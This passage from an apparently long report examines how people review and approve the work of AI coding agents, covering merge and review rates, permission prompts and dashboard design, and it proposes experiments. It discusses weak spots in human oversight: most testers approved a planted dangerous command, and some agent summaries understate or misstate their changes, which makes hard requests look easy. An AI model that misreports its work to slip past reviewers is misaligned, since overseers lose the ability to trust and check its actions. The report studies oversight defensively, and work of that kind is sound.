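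Russo notes that when a developer launches Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the pull request appears under her own account, and she may merge it herself. If she has been waiting for that one change, she isn't choosing it from a list. Russo also found that agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as people's in the same projects to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people produced with AI had no outside review or comment, and that these closed faster than other pull requests. Time to merge therefore depends heavily on whether anyone else reviewed the change.

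How often people review agents' pull requests varies a lot between samples. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people.

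The review rate was lowest for work by people who run fleets of agents. It fell below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that stayed active throughout. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so this group's work already got less review than other people's. Their colleagues may be avoiding so many pull requests, or the operators may be merging their own.

### Small changes and documentation

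AI agents' smaller changes are more likely to be merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of lines changed in merged and unmerged pull requests and found a Cliff's delta of 0.17. This means that if one pull request were picked at random from each group, the unmerged one would be larger about 58% of the time, ignoring ties, so size matters, but not overwhelmingly. Nachuma and Zibran found that larger changes were less likely to be merged even after adjusting for the agent and for whether anyone had reviewed them.

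The type of change also seems to matter, although the overall figures are misleading. Projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes. For features, the rates that Ehsani and colleagues give for each agent imply about 71% overall, so bug fixes look harder to get accepted than features. The rates for each agent mostly don't support that:

| Agent | Bug fixes merged | Features merged | Documentation merged |
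|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82% | 81% | 92% |
| Cursor | 68% | 60% | 74% |
| Claude Code | 57% | 57% | 75% |
| Devin | 43% | 54% | 71% |
| Copilot | 42% | 38% | 61% |

Bug fixes had at least as high a merge rate as features for every agent except Devin. Their overall rate is lower because Copilot, which had the lowest merge rate, wrote a quarter of the bug fixes but only about a ninth of the features. Documentation had a higher merge rate than features for all five agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar gap among pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on: 82.1% were accepted for documentation and 66.1% for features. The paper suggests that reviewers may hold documentation to a less strict standard.

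None of these comparisons shows what reviewers picked first. A project can accept most documentation changes and still review them last. Time to first review is a better measure, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) shows that researchers can calculate it from AIDev's records. But GitHub records when a reviewer submits a review, and she may have opened the change much earlier. Large changes can therefore seem to wait longer just because they take longer to read, as with the turnaround times of urgent scans. Pull requests that never get a review have no first-review time, so they drop out of the comparison.

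Differences between projects can create the same pattern. Russo estimates that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open lies between projects, after adjusting for the pull request, the agent and the project's recorded characteristics. If reviewers on one project get small changes and answer within an hour, while reviewers on another get large ones and answer within a day, the pooled data will show small changes moving faster even though no reviewer chose between small and large ones.

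The way an agent describes its work may also influence reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to pull requests with better-structured descriptions. A clear description might attract reviewers, but according to the paper, the changes themselves may have been simpler or better.

Nachuma and Zibran found that, among pull requests that received a review, those that waited longer for it were more likely to be merged. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers get to the promising changes first. Nachuma and Zibran attribute the result to how projects set priorities. Reviewers may also be able to reject obviously unwanted changes quickly, in which case the easiest ones to review would include rejections as well as approvals.

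### Abandoned pull requests

Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests and found that 228 (38%) had closed without any meaningful human interaction. One would expect this if reviewers kept passing over unattractive pull requests, but also if the developer who launched the agent lost interest or nobody was maintaining that part of the project. The sample was balanced across the five agents, so 38% isn't an estimate for all rejected pull requests.

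*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also looks at "ghosting", where an agent abandons a pull request after a reviewer gives feedback. It gives the overall rate as 3.8% in one place and 10% in another. Even the lower rate could affect which cases reviewers choose, because a reviewer whose comments nobody acted on has a good reason to prefer changes that need no comments.

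### A company where reviewers fell behind

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The paper describes the merge rate as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly.

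The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

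The apparent doubling in reviewers' productivity comes from counting finished reviews. Like patients per shift in the emergency department, this count doesn't measure what each case required. Reviewers might have picked the changes that needed no comment, read less carefully, or relied on the automated review to catch the problems, and the record would be the same for all three.

He and colleagues also divide the life of a pull request into phases. The table shows their estimates for the period after the target, converted to percentages. Each estimate compares AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the number of lines and files changed.

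| Phase | Extra time for AI-authored pull requests |
|---|---|
| First commit (saved piece of work) to opening | −3% |
| Opening to first human review | +15% |
| First human review to merging or closing | +20% |
| Whole cycle | +22% |

The second row comes closest to showing a choice, since reviewers who disliked AI-written code would leave it waiting. But this phase ends when a person first posts a comment or review, so it includes reading time. Its length also depends on the time of day. Off-hours activity at the company rose from 7% to 11% of recorded events, and a pull request opened at ten in the evening may wait until morning even if it is the first one a colleague picks.

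The adjustment for size makes it harder to tell whether reviewers picked easy work first. After the target, AI-authored pull requests had a median of 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others. If reviewers put off AI-authored work because it was long, the adjustment would remove that delay from the 15%. He and colleagues report waits by authorship and by depth of review, but not separately for small and large changes, so their study can't show whether reviewers took the small ones first.

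It shows that the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the 2025 peak, after which the figure fell. Among merged pull requests that got a written human review, the same figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Over the same period, the share of merged pull requests with such a review dropped from a peak of about 48% to 21%. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human reviewers, because the reviews themselves didn't get faster.

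The comparison over time has a weakness. If simple changes increasingly skip written review, the changes that still get it will be harder on average, and they would take longer to review even if every reviewer worked as before. The company had also begun to approve some changes automatically. That separates easy work from hard work by company policy, so it is little evidence of what an individual reviewer would pick from a list.

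### What reviewers say they put first

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. About 40% said they prioritise their review queue by importance or by where they can add the most value. A reviewer who really did this would often take a hard change first.

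People may describe their habits as better than a log would show. Experienced emergency doctors also put priority first in a ranking exercise, but nobody checked what they did on a busy shift. Only about 9% of the developers Newman and colleagues emailed responded, and those who care most about reviewing may have been more likely to reply.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about when they would review an AI-written pull request and when they would defer it. Most didn't object to AI authorship itself. They wanted the pull request to be limited in scope, with a stated reason for the change and evidence that it worked, and they wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. They were more likely to defer a pull request, or pass it to someone else, if it lacked these.

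A pull request that meets these conditions is easier to review and probably better. A reviewer who chooses it first could be cherry-picking or sensibly refusing to do the submitter's work, depending on why the other pull request is hard. If the problem itself is difficult, somebody has to take it on eventually. If the submitter left out the explanation and the tests, sending the pull request back may be the right response, and it may teach the submitter to prepare the next one properly.

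Some evidence from actual projects suggests that people direct their attention by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for people's changes ranged only from 8% to 14%. The paper interprets this as triage by perceived risk.

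If that is right, reviewers were giving more attention to the riskier work, which is nearly the opposite of cherry-picking. But the developers who launch agents may just be more willing to merge their own test changes. A log of merges alone would also show many easy items finished quickly, which could make careful triage look like a preference for easy work.

### Approving one action at a time

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they don't approve everything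 automatically.

To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits with people becoming careless as they click through prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. All the testers were also working in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

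Experienced users also give up more of these decisions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on another Anthropic study, says that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. An unofficial summary, jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They may be moving from checking every step to watching for trouble, or the people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more to begin with.

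These figures show how carefully people check, but very little about which item they check first. A permission prompt normally stops the agent until the user answers, so the user has no list to choose from within one session. Someone running six agents could answer the simple prompts first and leave the difficult one waiting, but the published rates don't show what other prompts were waiting when each one was answered.

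### Data that could show a choice

Researchers could partly answer this question with public records by using timestamps to rebuild a project's list of open pull requests, as KC and colleagues did for waiting patients. AIDev isn't enough for this because its review tables leave out pull requests written by people, which the same reviewers could choose instead. For a different purpose, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) collected a more complete list, with every pull request opened in 4,088 GitHub projects between December 2024 and September 2026.

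In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa and Zaidman (2025) used the order of reviewers' comments to study the order in which they reviewed files within 23,241 pull requests. The data comes from before agents wrote many pull requests. In 44.6% of the pull requests, reviewers didn't follow the alphabetical order in which GitHub lists files. In about a fifth of those, they went from the largest change to the smallest. This shows that reviewers don't always start with the least work within a pull request, but not how they choose between pull requests.

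A rebuilt list would still contain errors. An open pull request may be waiting for its author, and a reviewer may work on several projects or respond to a colleague's message. She may also open a hard change, look at it for two minutes and leave with no record of the visit, which is the behaviour researchers would want to see.

A company that hosts its own code could record what is missing. For each choice, the log would need:

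- every item the reviewer could see, in the order shown;
- each item's age, urgency, size and readiness for review;
- how well the reviewer knew that part of the code;
- when she opened an item, and whether she left it without a decision.

Researchers would also need an estimate of how long each item would take, based only on what the reviewer could see before opening it. They could then give each waiting item *j* a score and model the chance that she picks it:

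*V*ⱼ = −*b* × (expected minutes) + *c* × (hours waiting) + terms for urgency, readiness and familiarity,

P(picks *j*) = exp(*V*ⱼ) / (sum of exp(*V*) over all waiting items).

The number *b* measures how strongly a reviewer favors short items after allowing for age, urgency, readiness and familiarity. If *b* were 0.02, a reviewer choosing between a 5-minute and a 45-minute change that were otherwise alike would have odds of *e*^(0.02 × 40), or about 2.2 to 1, of picking the short one, which is 69% of the time. If she chose only by the other four factors, *b* would be close to zero.

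Even this wouldn't show whether free choice does harm. To test that, a team could randomly assign each week to one of two rules: reviewers choose freely, or they take the oldest ready change. It could then compare how much expected review work they finished, how long the hard changes waited, and how many faults turned up later.

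## How an agent-approval dashboard could invite or prevent easy-first picking

Dashboards for supervising AI agents share several of the conditions under which doctors and laboratory volunteers picked easy work, but nobody seems to have tested whether supervisors do the same. Software companies document the dashboards' features, but how people would respond to those features has to be inferred from studies of other work.

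### What the lists show

Anthropic released agent view as a research preview in May 2026. It lists a person's background sessions in Claude Code on a single screen, where each session is usually an agent working on one task. According to Anthropic, each row shows the session's name, its age and a one-line summary. The groups that need a person, "Ready for review" and "Needs input", sit above the working and completed sessions. The supervisor can open any row, pin it to the top or move it within its group.

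An unanswered request stays on the list, even if the computer restarts. While an agent waits for permission, its process keeps running. If the agent ended its turn with a question, the software stops the process after about an hour to free resources, but the session resumes when the supervisor replies.

Microsoft's *Use the Agents window* describes a window in VS Code, the company's code editor, that lists each session with its status and how much it has changed. The supervisor can select any session. By default, the list groups sessions by project folder, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent sessions in VS Code*. An optional "Inbox mode" lets her dismiss or defer a session without stopping it. Neither guide mentions a time limit for answering, and a container (an isolated copy of the working environment) doesn't shut down for inactivity while a session in it is waiting for input.

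GitHub's website lists the most recent sessions first. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that the supervisor must open a session to see how long it has run and how much text the model has processed. Newest-first order is common elsewhere too. Fruxon's *Lists approval requests for the given agent, newest first* describes it for a product in which each request represents a halted agent. GitLab's *Session List Redesign* criticizes the company's current list as a reverse chronological log that mixes sessions needing an answer with finished ones.

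A newest-first list can leave old requests waiting even when a supervisor isn't picking the easy ones, because she reaches the old ones last if she works down from the top. She may also never notice them. In *Feature Request*, a user of the coding tool Antigravity asks for a single list of waiting chats because he has to search through project folders to find them. This is only one person's complaint, but it suggests that hard requests can go unanswered because people forget them, not only because people avoid them.

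### Which conditions carry over

The people in the human studies could see some sign of how much work a case would take. VS Code's change statistics give supervisors such a sign. GitHub (2026) reports that the July releases also show the lines added and deleted in each file during review. Agent view has no size column, but the text of a question often shows how much work it will take. "Which time zone should the report use?" takes less work to answer than "Is this new login system ready?" The supervisor can also answer a multiple-choice question from the list by pressing a number and Enter, but she has to open the session to answer a permission prompt.

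These three products leave the supervisor completely free to choose her next case. Whether she is under high load depends on how many agents she runs. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* describes early users who start several tasks at once and come back to a list of pull requests ready for review. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an internal study at Anthropic in which employees managed competing requests from agents and built their own tools for sorting them.

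The same paper gives a reason why load might rise even when agents behave sensibly. It models agents that each lack one piece of information and can either search for it or ask the person they share. In one example, a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer and the person is free half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so it needs the person half the time. An agent with other work to do should ask immediately and keep working. Half the time the person is free and answers. Otherwise the agent searches, and half of those searches fail, so it needs the person 75% of the time overall.

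These products only partly reward supervisors for the number of requests they handle. Nobody earns a fee per approval, as the remote radiologists did per scan. But agent view counts the sessions waiting for input and briefly shows how many have finished, and a two-minute answer lowers the waiting count as much as a thirty-minute one. Given the laboratory evidence that people like to finish things, it is plausible that supervisors would pick easy requests to lower the count, though the effect could be small. They would have a much stronger reason to do so if a manager used the count to judge their performance.

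The condition that carries over least to agent dashboards is that nobody owns the cases left behind. A supervisor started most of the sessions in agent view herself, so she will see a skipped request again, as a radiologist with an assigned list would. On GitHub, colleagues can view a session that someone has shared with them, but they can't steer it. Dailybot's *Agent Inbox overview* instead describes a central queue from which team members assign, approve or redirect requests from coding agents, so a hard request that one person avoids can be left for a colleague.

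If supervisors behave like the doctors in these studies, those with personal lists would probably put hard requests off, and those with a team queue would probably leave some of them to others. The evidence for the first prediction comes mainly from the radiologists with assigned lists, who favoured short scans but also had many unrecorded reasons for changing the order. The evidence for the second comes from the remote radiologists and the emergency doctors.

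### Agents that stand idle

Agents differ from patients and scans in ways that could make the prediction wrong, but one difference strengthens the prediction that a supervisor will take short requests first. An agent waiting for an answer may be doing nothing. A supervisor who answers ten short questions lets ten agents resume work, while one who spends the same time on a long review lets at most one resume. This also weakens the case for calling her choice a fault, since restarting ten agents may be what her employer wants.

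However, an agent in Wang and colleagues' model can work on other parts of its task while its question waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Skipping that agent's question holds up less work, so a supervisor who knows this has less reason to hurry to it. Withdrawal also clears some neglected questions without a person's help, but not those that need a decision only the supervisor can make, which probably include many of the hard ones.

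### Requests that depend on one another

One agent may be writing a web page that needs a database another agent hasn't finished. Microsoft advises people to complete the prerequisite first. A supervisor has a reason to take a hard request early if it holds up several others, which weakens the prediction that she will pick the easy ones first. But she has to know about the dependency, and neither agent view nor the Agents window is described as marking dependencies in its list.

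Even a reviewer who knows how many agents each request holds up shouldn't always take the hard one first. Suppose a minute of idle time matters equally for every agent. A 30-minute request that holds up ten agents frees one agent for every three minutes of review, while a two-minute request that holds up one agent frees it in two minutes. Judged by idle time alone, the hard request should come first only if it holds up more than fifteen agents.

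Wang and colleagues prove a more surprising result, which is that no score calculated for each task separately always gives the right order. They give an example with three tasks, all waiting for one missing fact each:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the agent can find the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because it is the most urgent. If C is waiting as well, the person should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free to answer C next. With all three waiting, starting with B instead of A reduces the expected total loss slightly, from 7.65 to 7.36. With only A and B waiting, the two choices differ by less than 1%.

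A supervisor who follows the best order can therefore look inconsistent to someone who judges each request separately. The model doesn't show whether short requests should go first, because every answer in it takes equally long. It also describes what a well-informed controller should do and includes no data on what people choose.

### Summaries that make work look easy

Unlike patients and scans, agents largely write their own entries in the reviewer's list. In agent view, a small model writes a summary at the end of each turn, and a session that is waiting shows the agent's question. If this text leaves out half of what the agent changed, a hard request looks easy, whether or not the agent intended it.

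Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from the AIDev dataset and flagged 1.7% as matching poorly. That rate is rough, since their automatic score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample. Two annotators then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. Of these, 22.0% understated the scope of the change. More of them, 45.4%, claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, which might make a request look like more work than it is.

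The errors went in both directions, and most descriptions had no serious mismatch. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. There is little sign that poor descriptions helped changes get accepted. Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. But more than half of the flagged ones came from GitHub Copilot, and projects merged only 3.4% of those, so the gap partly reflects which agent wrote the pull requests.

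Misleading summaries make supervisors more likely to pick requests that look easy, but less likely to leave the hard ones. A supervisor may open a hard request early because its summary makes it look simple. She might then give it two minutes when it needs thirty. The hospital studies offer little guidance on this, because nobody in them was rewriting the list to make cases look simpler.

### Small approvals with large consequences

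An approval request that takes seconds to read can still be the most consequential decision of the day, since a command that deletes a customer database may be one line long. In medicine, a scan that is quick to read can also reveal an emergency, but the urgency label gives the doctor some warning. If a dashboard labeled possible damage in a similar way, supervisors might sort by risk, as many code reviewers say they do, which would weaken the prediction that they pick easy cases first.

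Without such a mark, a supervisor who picks easy cases first would reach the dangerous one-line command early, in the middle of a run of harmless ones. Reaching it early doesn't seem to be much protection, since most of the professional testers in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command. The order of review may matter less here than how much attention each request gets.

### Two hours with 24 requests

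Suppose a supervisor has 120 minutes to review 24 requests. Twenty of them take 2 minutes each and four take 30 minutes each, so reviewing them all would take 160 minutes. These numbers are invented.

If she takes the easy requests first, she finishes them in 40 minutes. In the remaining 80 she finishes two hard ones and gets 20 minutes into a third. If she instead takes a proportional mix of five easy requests for every hard one, she finishes 15 easy requests and 3 hard ones. Suppose also that 1% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones contain a fault, and that a full review always finds it.

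| | Easy first | Proportional mix |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| The dashboard reads | 92% | 75% |
| Still open | 2 hard | 5 easy, 1 hard |
| Review work left | 40 min | 40 min |
| Expected faults still waiting | 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 | 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.25 |

She does two hours' work either way, but the dashboard makes the easy-first order look much better. The effect of the remaining faults depends on how the system treats unanswered requests.

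**If they block**, as in agent view, the faults do no harm yet, and easy-first has an advantage. Assume every agent sits idle until the supervisor finishes its request. The agents then lose a combined 13.8 hours during her two hours if she takes the easy requests first, and 27.5 if she works through the mix. The two agents still waiting at the end may have the most important tasks, but an employer who mainly wants to reduce idle time should prefer easy-first.

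**If they lapse**, the system cancels the action, so the faults never get through but sound work is lost. On average, easy-first loses 1.6 sound hard requests, while the mix loses 0.8 sound hard requests and about five sound easy ones. If a supervisor takes the easy ones first every day, certain kinds of hard task might never get done, however often the agents resubmit them.

**If they pass**, the system carries out the action without a review. Over 100 such sessions, about 40 faults would get through with easy-first and 25 with the mix. None of the guides described above has a rule that passes an unanswered request. VS Code's experimental "agent merge" feature comes close, since a supervisor can set it to merge a change once the required checks and approvals are in place. If a project requires no human approval, the change could be merged without anyone reading it.

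The gap between 40 and 25 faults is fragile because it depends on the session ending when the third hard review is two-thirds done. If it ended ten minutes later, both orders would leave exactly one hard request and 0.2 expected faults. If similar batches kept arriving and the supervisor could carry half-finished reviews over, the two orders would leave nearly the same average number of faults per batch, 0.27 for easy-first and 0.25 for the mix.

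The order matters more when a fault in a hard request does more damage. Suppose a fault in an easy request counts as 1 unit of damage and a fault in a hard one counts as 10. The long-run damage per batch is then 2.67 under easy-first and 2.05 under the mix. If the supervisor spent all 120 minutes on the four hard requests, only the easy ones would pass unread, and the expected damage would be 0.2. The dashboard would show 17%, even though this would be by far the best use of her time.

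### Changes to the dashboard

No published trial seems to have tested a remedy for easy-first picking on agent requests, and the studies of assigned cases don't isolate the effect of stopping reviewers from choosing their own. Claims about how each design choice would work on an approval dashboard are therefore largely inference.

Showing one request at a time removes both the choice and the time spent choosing. It works badly if the next request needs 30 minutes and the supervisor has a meeting in 10. It also hides the other requests, so she can't notice that two agents are asking the same question. A sensible version would let her say how long she has and would group related questions.

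The dashboard could also sort requests by the c-mu rule, which divides the harm from delay by the expected review time. This would usually put easy requests first as well, but it would move up hard ones whose delay would do serious harm. Software could estimate part of that harm by counting idle agents and dependent tasks, but only a person is likely to know that the sales team needs a result by noon.

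The estimates of review time shouldn't come from the agent that made the request, because an agent that underestimates the work would move up the list. Past review times for similar changes would be safer. Unlike a simple score, Wang and colleagues' own policy also estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. But it requires the probability that each agent will find its answer alone, which few companies could supply today.

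A simpler option is an age limit that moves a request to the top after, say, two hours, whatever its size. The limit would have to count from when the request was made. In agent view, the age on a row runs from the start of the session, and the supervisor has to open a preview to see the time spent waiting. A session that began three hours ago and asked its question a minute ago therefore looks older than one that began an hour ago and has been waiting for 50 minutes. GitLab plans to show how long a session has been in its current state and what, if anything, has verified a finished session. The verification information would help a supervisor see which requests still need a careful review.

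Supervisors could also keep their free choice but give a reason when they skip a request, for instance:

- another person knows this part of the project better;
- the agent has to supply more information first;
- there isn't enough time before the next interruption.

VS Code's Inbox mode lets people defer a session, and Microsoft doesn't mention any requirement to give a reason. Asking for one would help distinguish avoidance from good judgement, and the dashboard could automatically send requests deferred out of good judgement back to the agent. But people might get into the habit of clicking whichever reason is nearest.

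Weighting the counts by expected time would put the mix ahead of easy-first in the example. Easy-first closes requests worth 100 of the 160 minutes, or 63%, while the mix closes 120, or 75%. The mix comes out ahead partly because the unfinished third review gets no credit. This is probably the easiest change on the list to make, and supervisors could still choose their own requests. It would do little for someone who picks easy requests because she is tired.

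Approving easy requests automatically would also leave reviewers fewer requests to choose from. If the 20 easy requests in the example went through without review, the supervisor could finish all four hard ones in her two hours. The 0.2 expected faults in the easy requests would go uncaught, which is worthwhile only if the software can identify which requests are easy and harmless.

Training, as well as design, might help. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which tests an interface for running several coding agents, reports that six participants thought about working with the agents in terms of managing people. Some researchers matched agents to tasks much as they would research assistants. The paper proposes teaching people how to divide their attention and when to intervene, but says it isn't yet known whether training based on human management helps people supervise agents better.

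### Signs that supervisors are picking

Kagan's measure of cherry-picking could mislead a manager even with a log of what was on the list at each choice. The measure counts how often someone picks a job smaller than the oldest one. If the list has 20 easy and 4 hard requests in random order of age, a reviewer choosing at random would do this on her first pick 14% of the time, and one who always takes an easy request would do it 17% of the time. The figures are close because the oldest request is usually easy, which leaves nothing smaller to pick.

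Where the hard requests fall in the order of answering shows far more clearly whether the supervisor picks easy ones first. If she chooses at random or by age, the four hard requests out of 24 will have an average position of 12.5. If she leaves them all until last, their average position will be 22.5. When new requests keep arriving, each pick has to be compared with a random choice from the requests waiting at that moment.

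Other warning signs need less analysis:

- the number of open requests falls while the expected minutes of work left do not;
- hard requests wait longer than easy ones with the same urgency and the same number of idle agents;
- supervisors open hard requests and leave without deciding more often than they do with easy ones;
- reviewing pauses when only hard requests remain.

Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. A supervisor may leave a request because she has gone to ask a colleague about it, or pause because hard reviews are tiring. The signs would justify asking her why, but wouldn't show that she is avoiding work.

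### A randomised test

An experiment could remove most of these doubts. The researchers would recruit people who already supervise several agents and give them batches of 24 prepared requests in a test copy of a software project. Beforehand, other reviewers would measure how long each request takes to review, and the researchers would plant faults in some of them. Each participant would have two hours, which would be too short to finish all the work.

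In the first part, supervisors would choose freely, and the researchers would randomly vary two features of each batch. Half of the batches would show the size of each change on the list, and half would hide it. Separately, half would come while the supervisor was already overseeing a few other agents, and half while the supervisor was overseeing many. The first comparison would test whether seeing the size of each change causes easy-first picking. The second would test the effect of workload while people are still carrying it, which the typing experiments didn't do.

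The main outcome would be the average position of the hard requests. If picks were otherwise random, about 40 batches in each group would usually be enough to detect a shift of two places. Real supervisors have habits, so the study would need more batches and should compare each supervisor with herself where possible.

A second part would compare three ways of running the list: free choice, one request at a time in order of arrival, and free choice with an age limit. The researchers would measure how many expected minutes of review people finished, how long the agents stood idle, how long the hard requests waited and how many planted faults were left. Comparing faults would require a larger study than comparing positions, since detecting a difference as large as 0.4 against 0.25 faults per batch would take roughly 185 batches in each group. The researchers should also count the faults that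 supervisors approved, because getting hard requests opened sooner is no improvement if people then rush them.

People using a test copy of the dashboard have no customers to disappoint, and they may choose more carefully because someone is watching. A company running a week-by-week trial of the same rules on real work would have to decide in advance what happens to unanswered requests, because supervisors have less to fear from leaving a request if they know it will be blocked than if they know it will go through.

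The prediction would be wrong if supervisors choosing freely under heavy load answered the hard requests around 12th or 13th on average, whether or not the list showed each request's size. There would then be little reason to restrict their choice to prevent cherry-picking.
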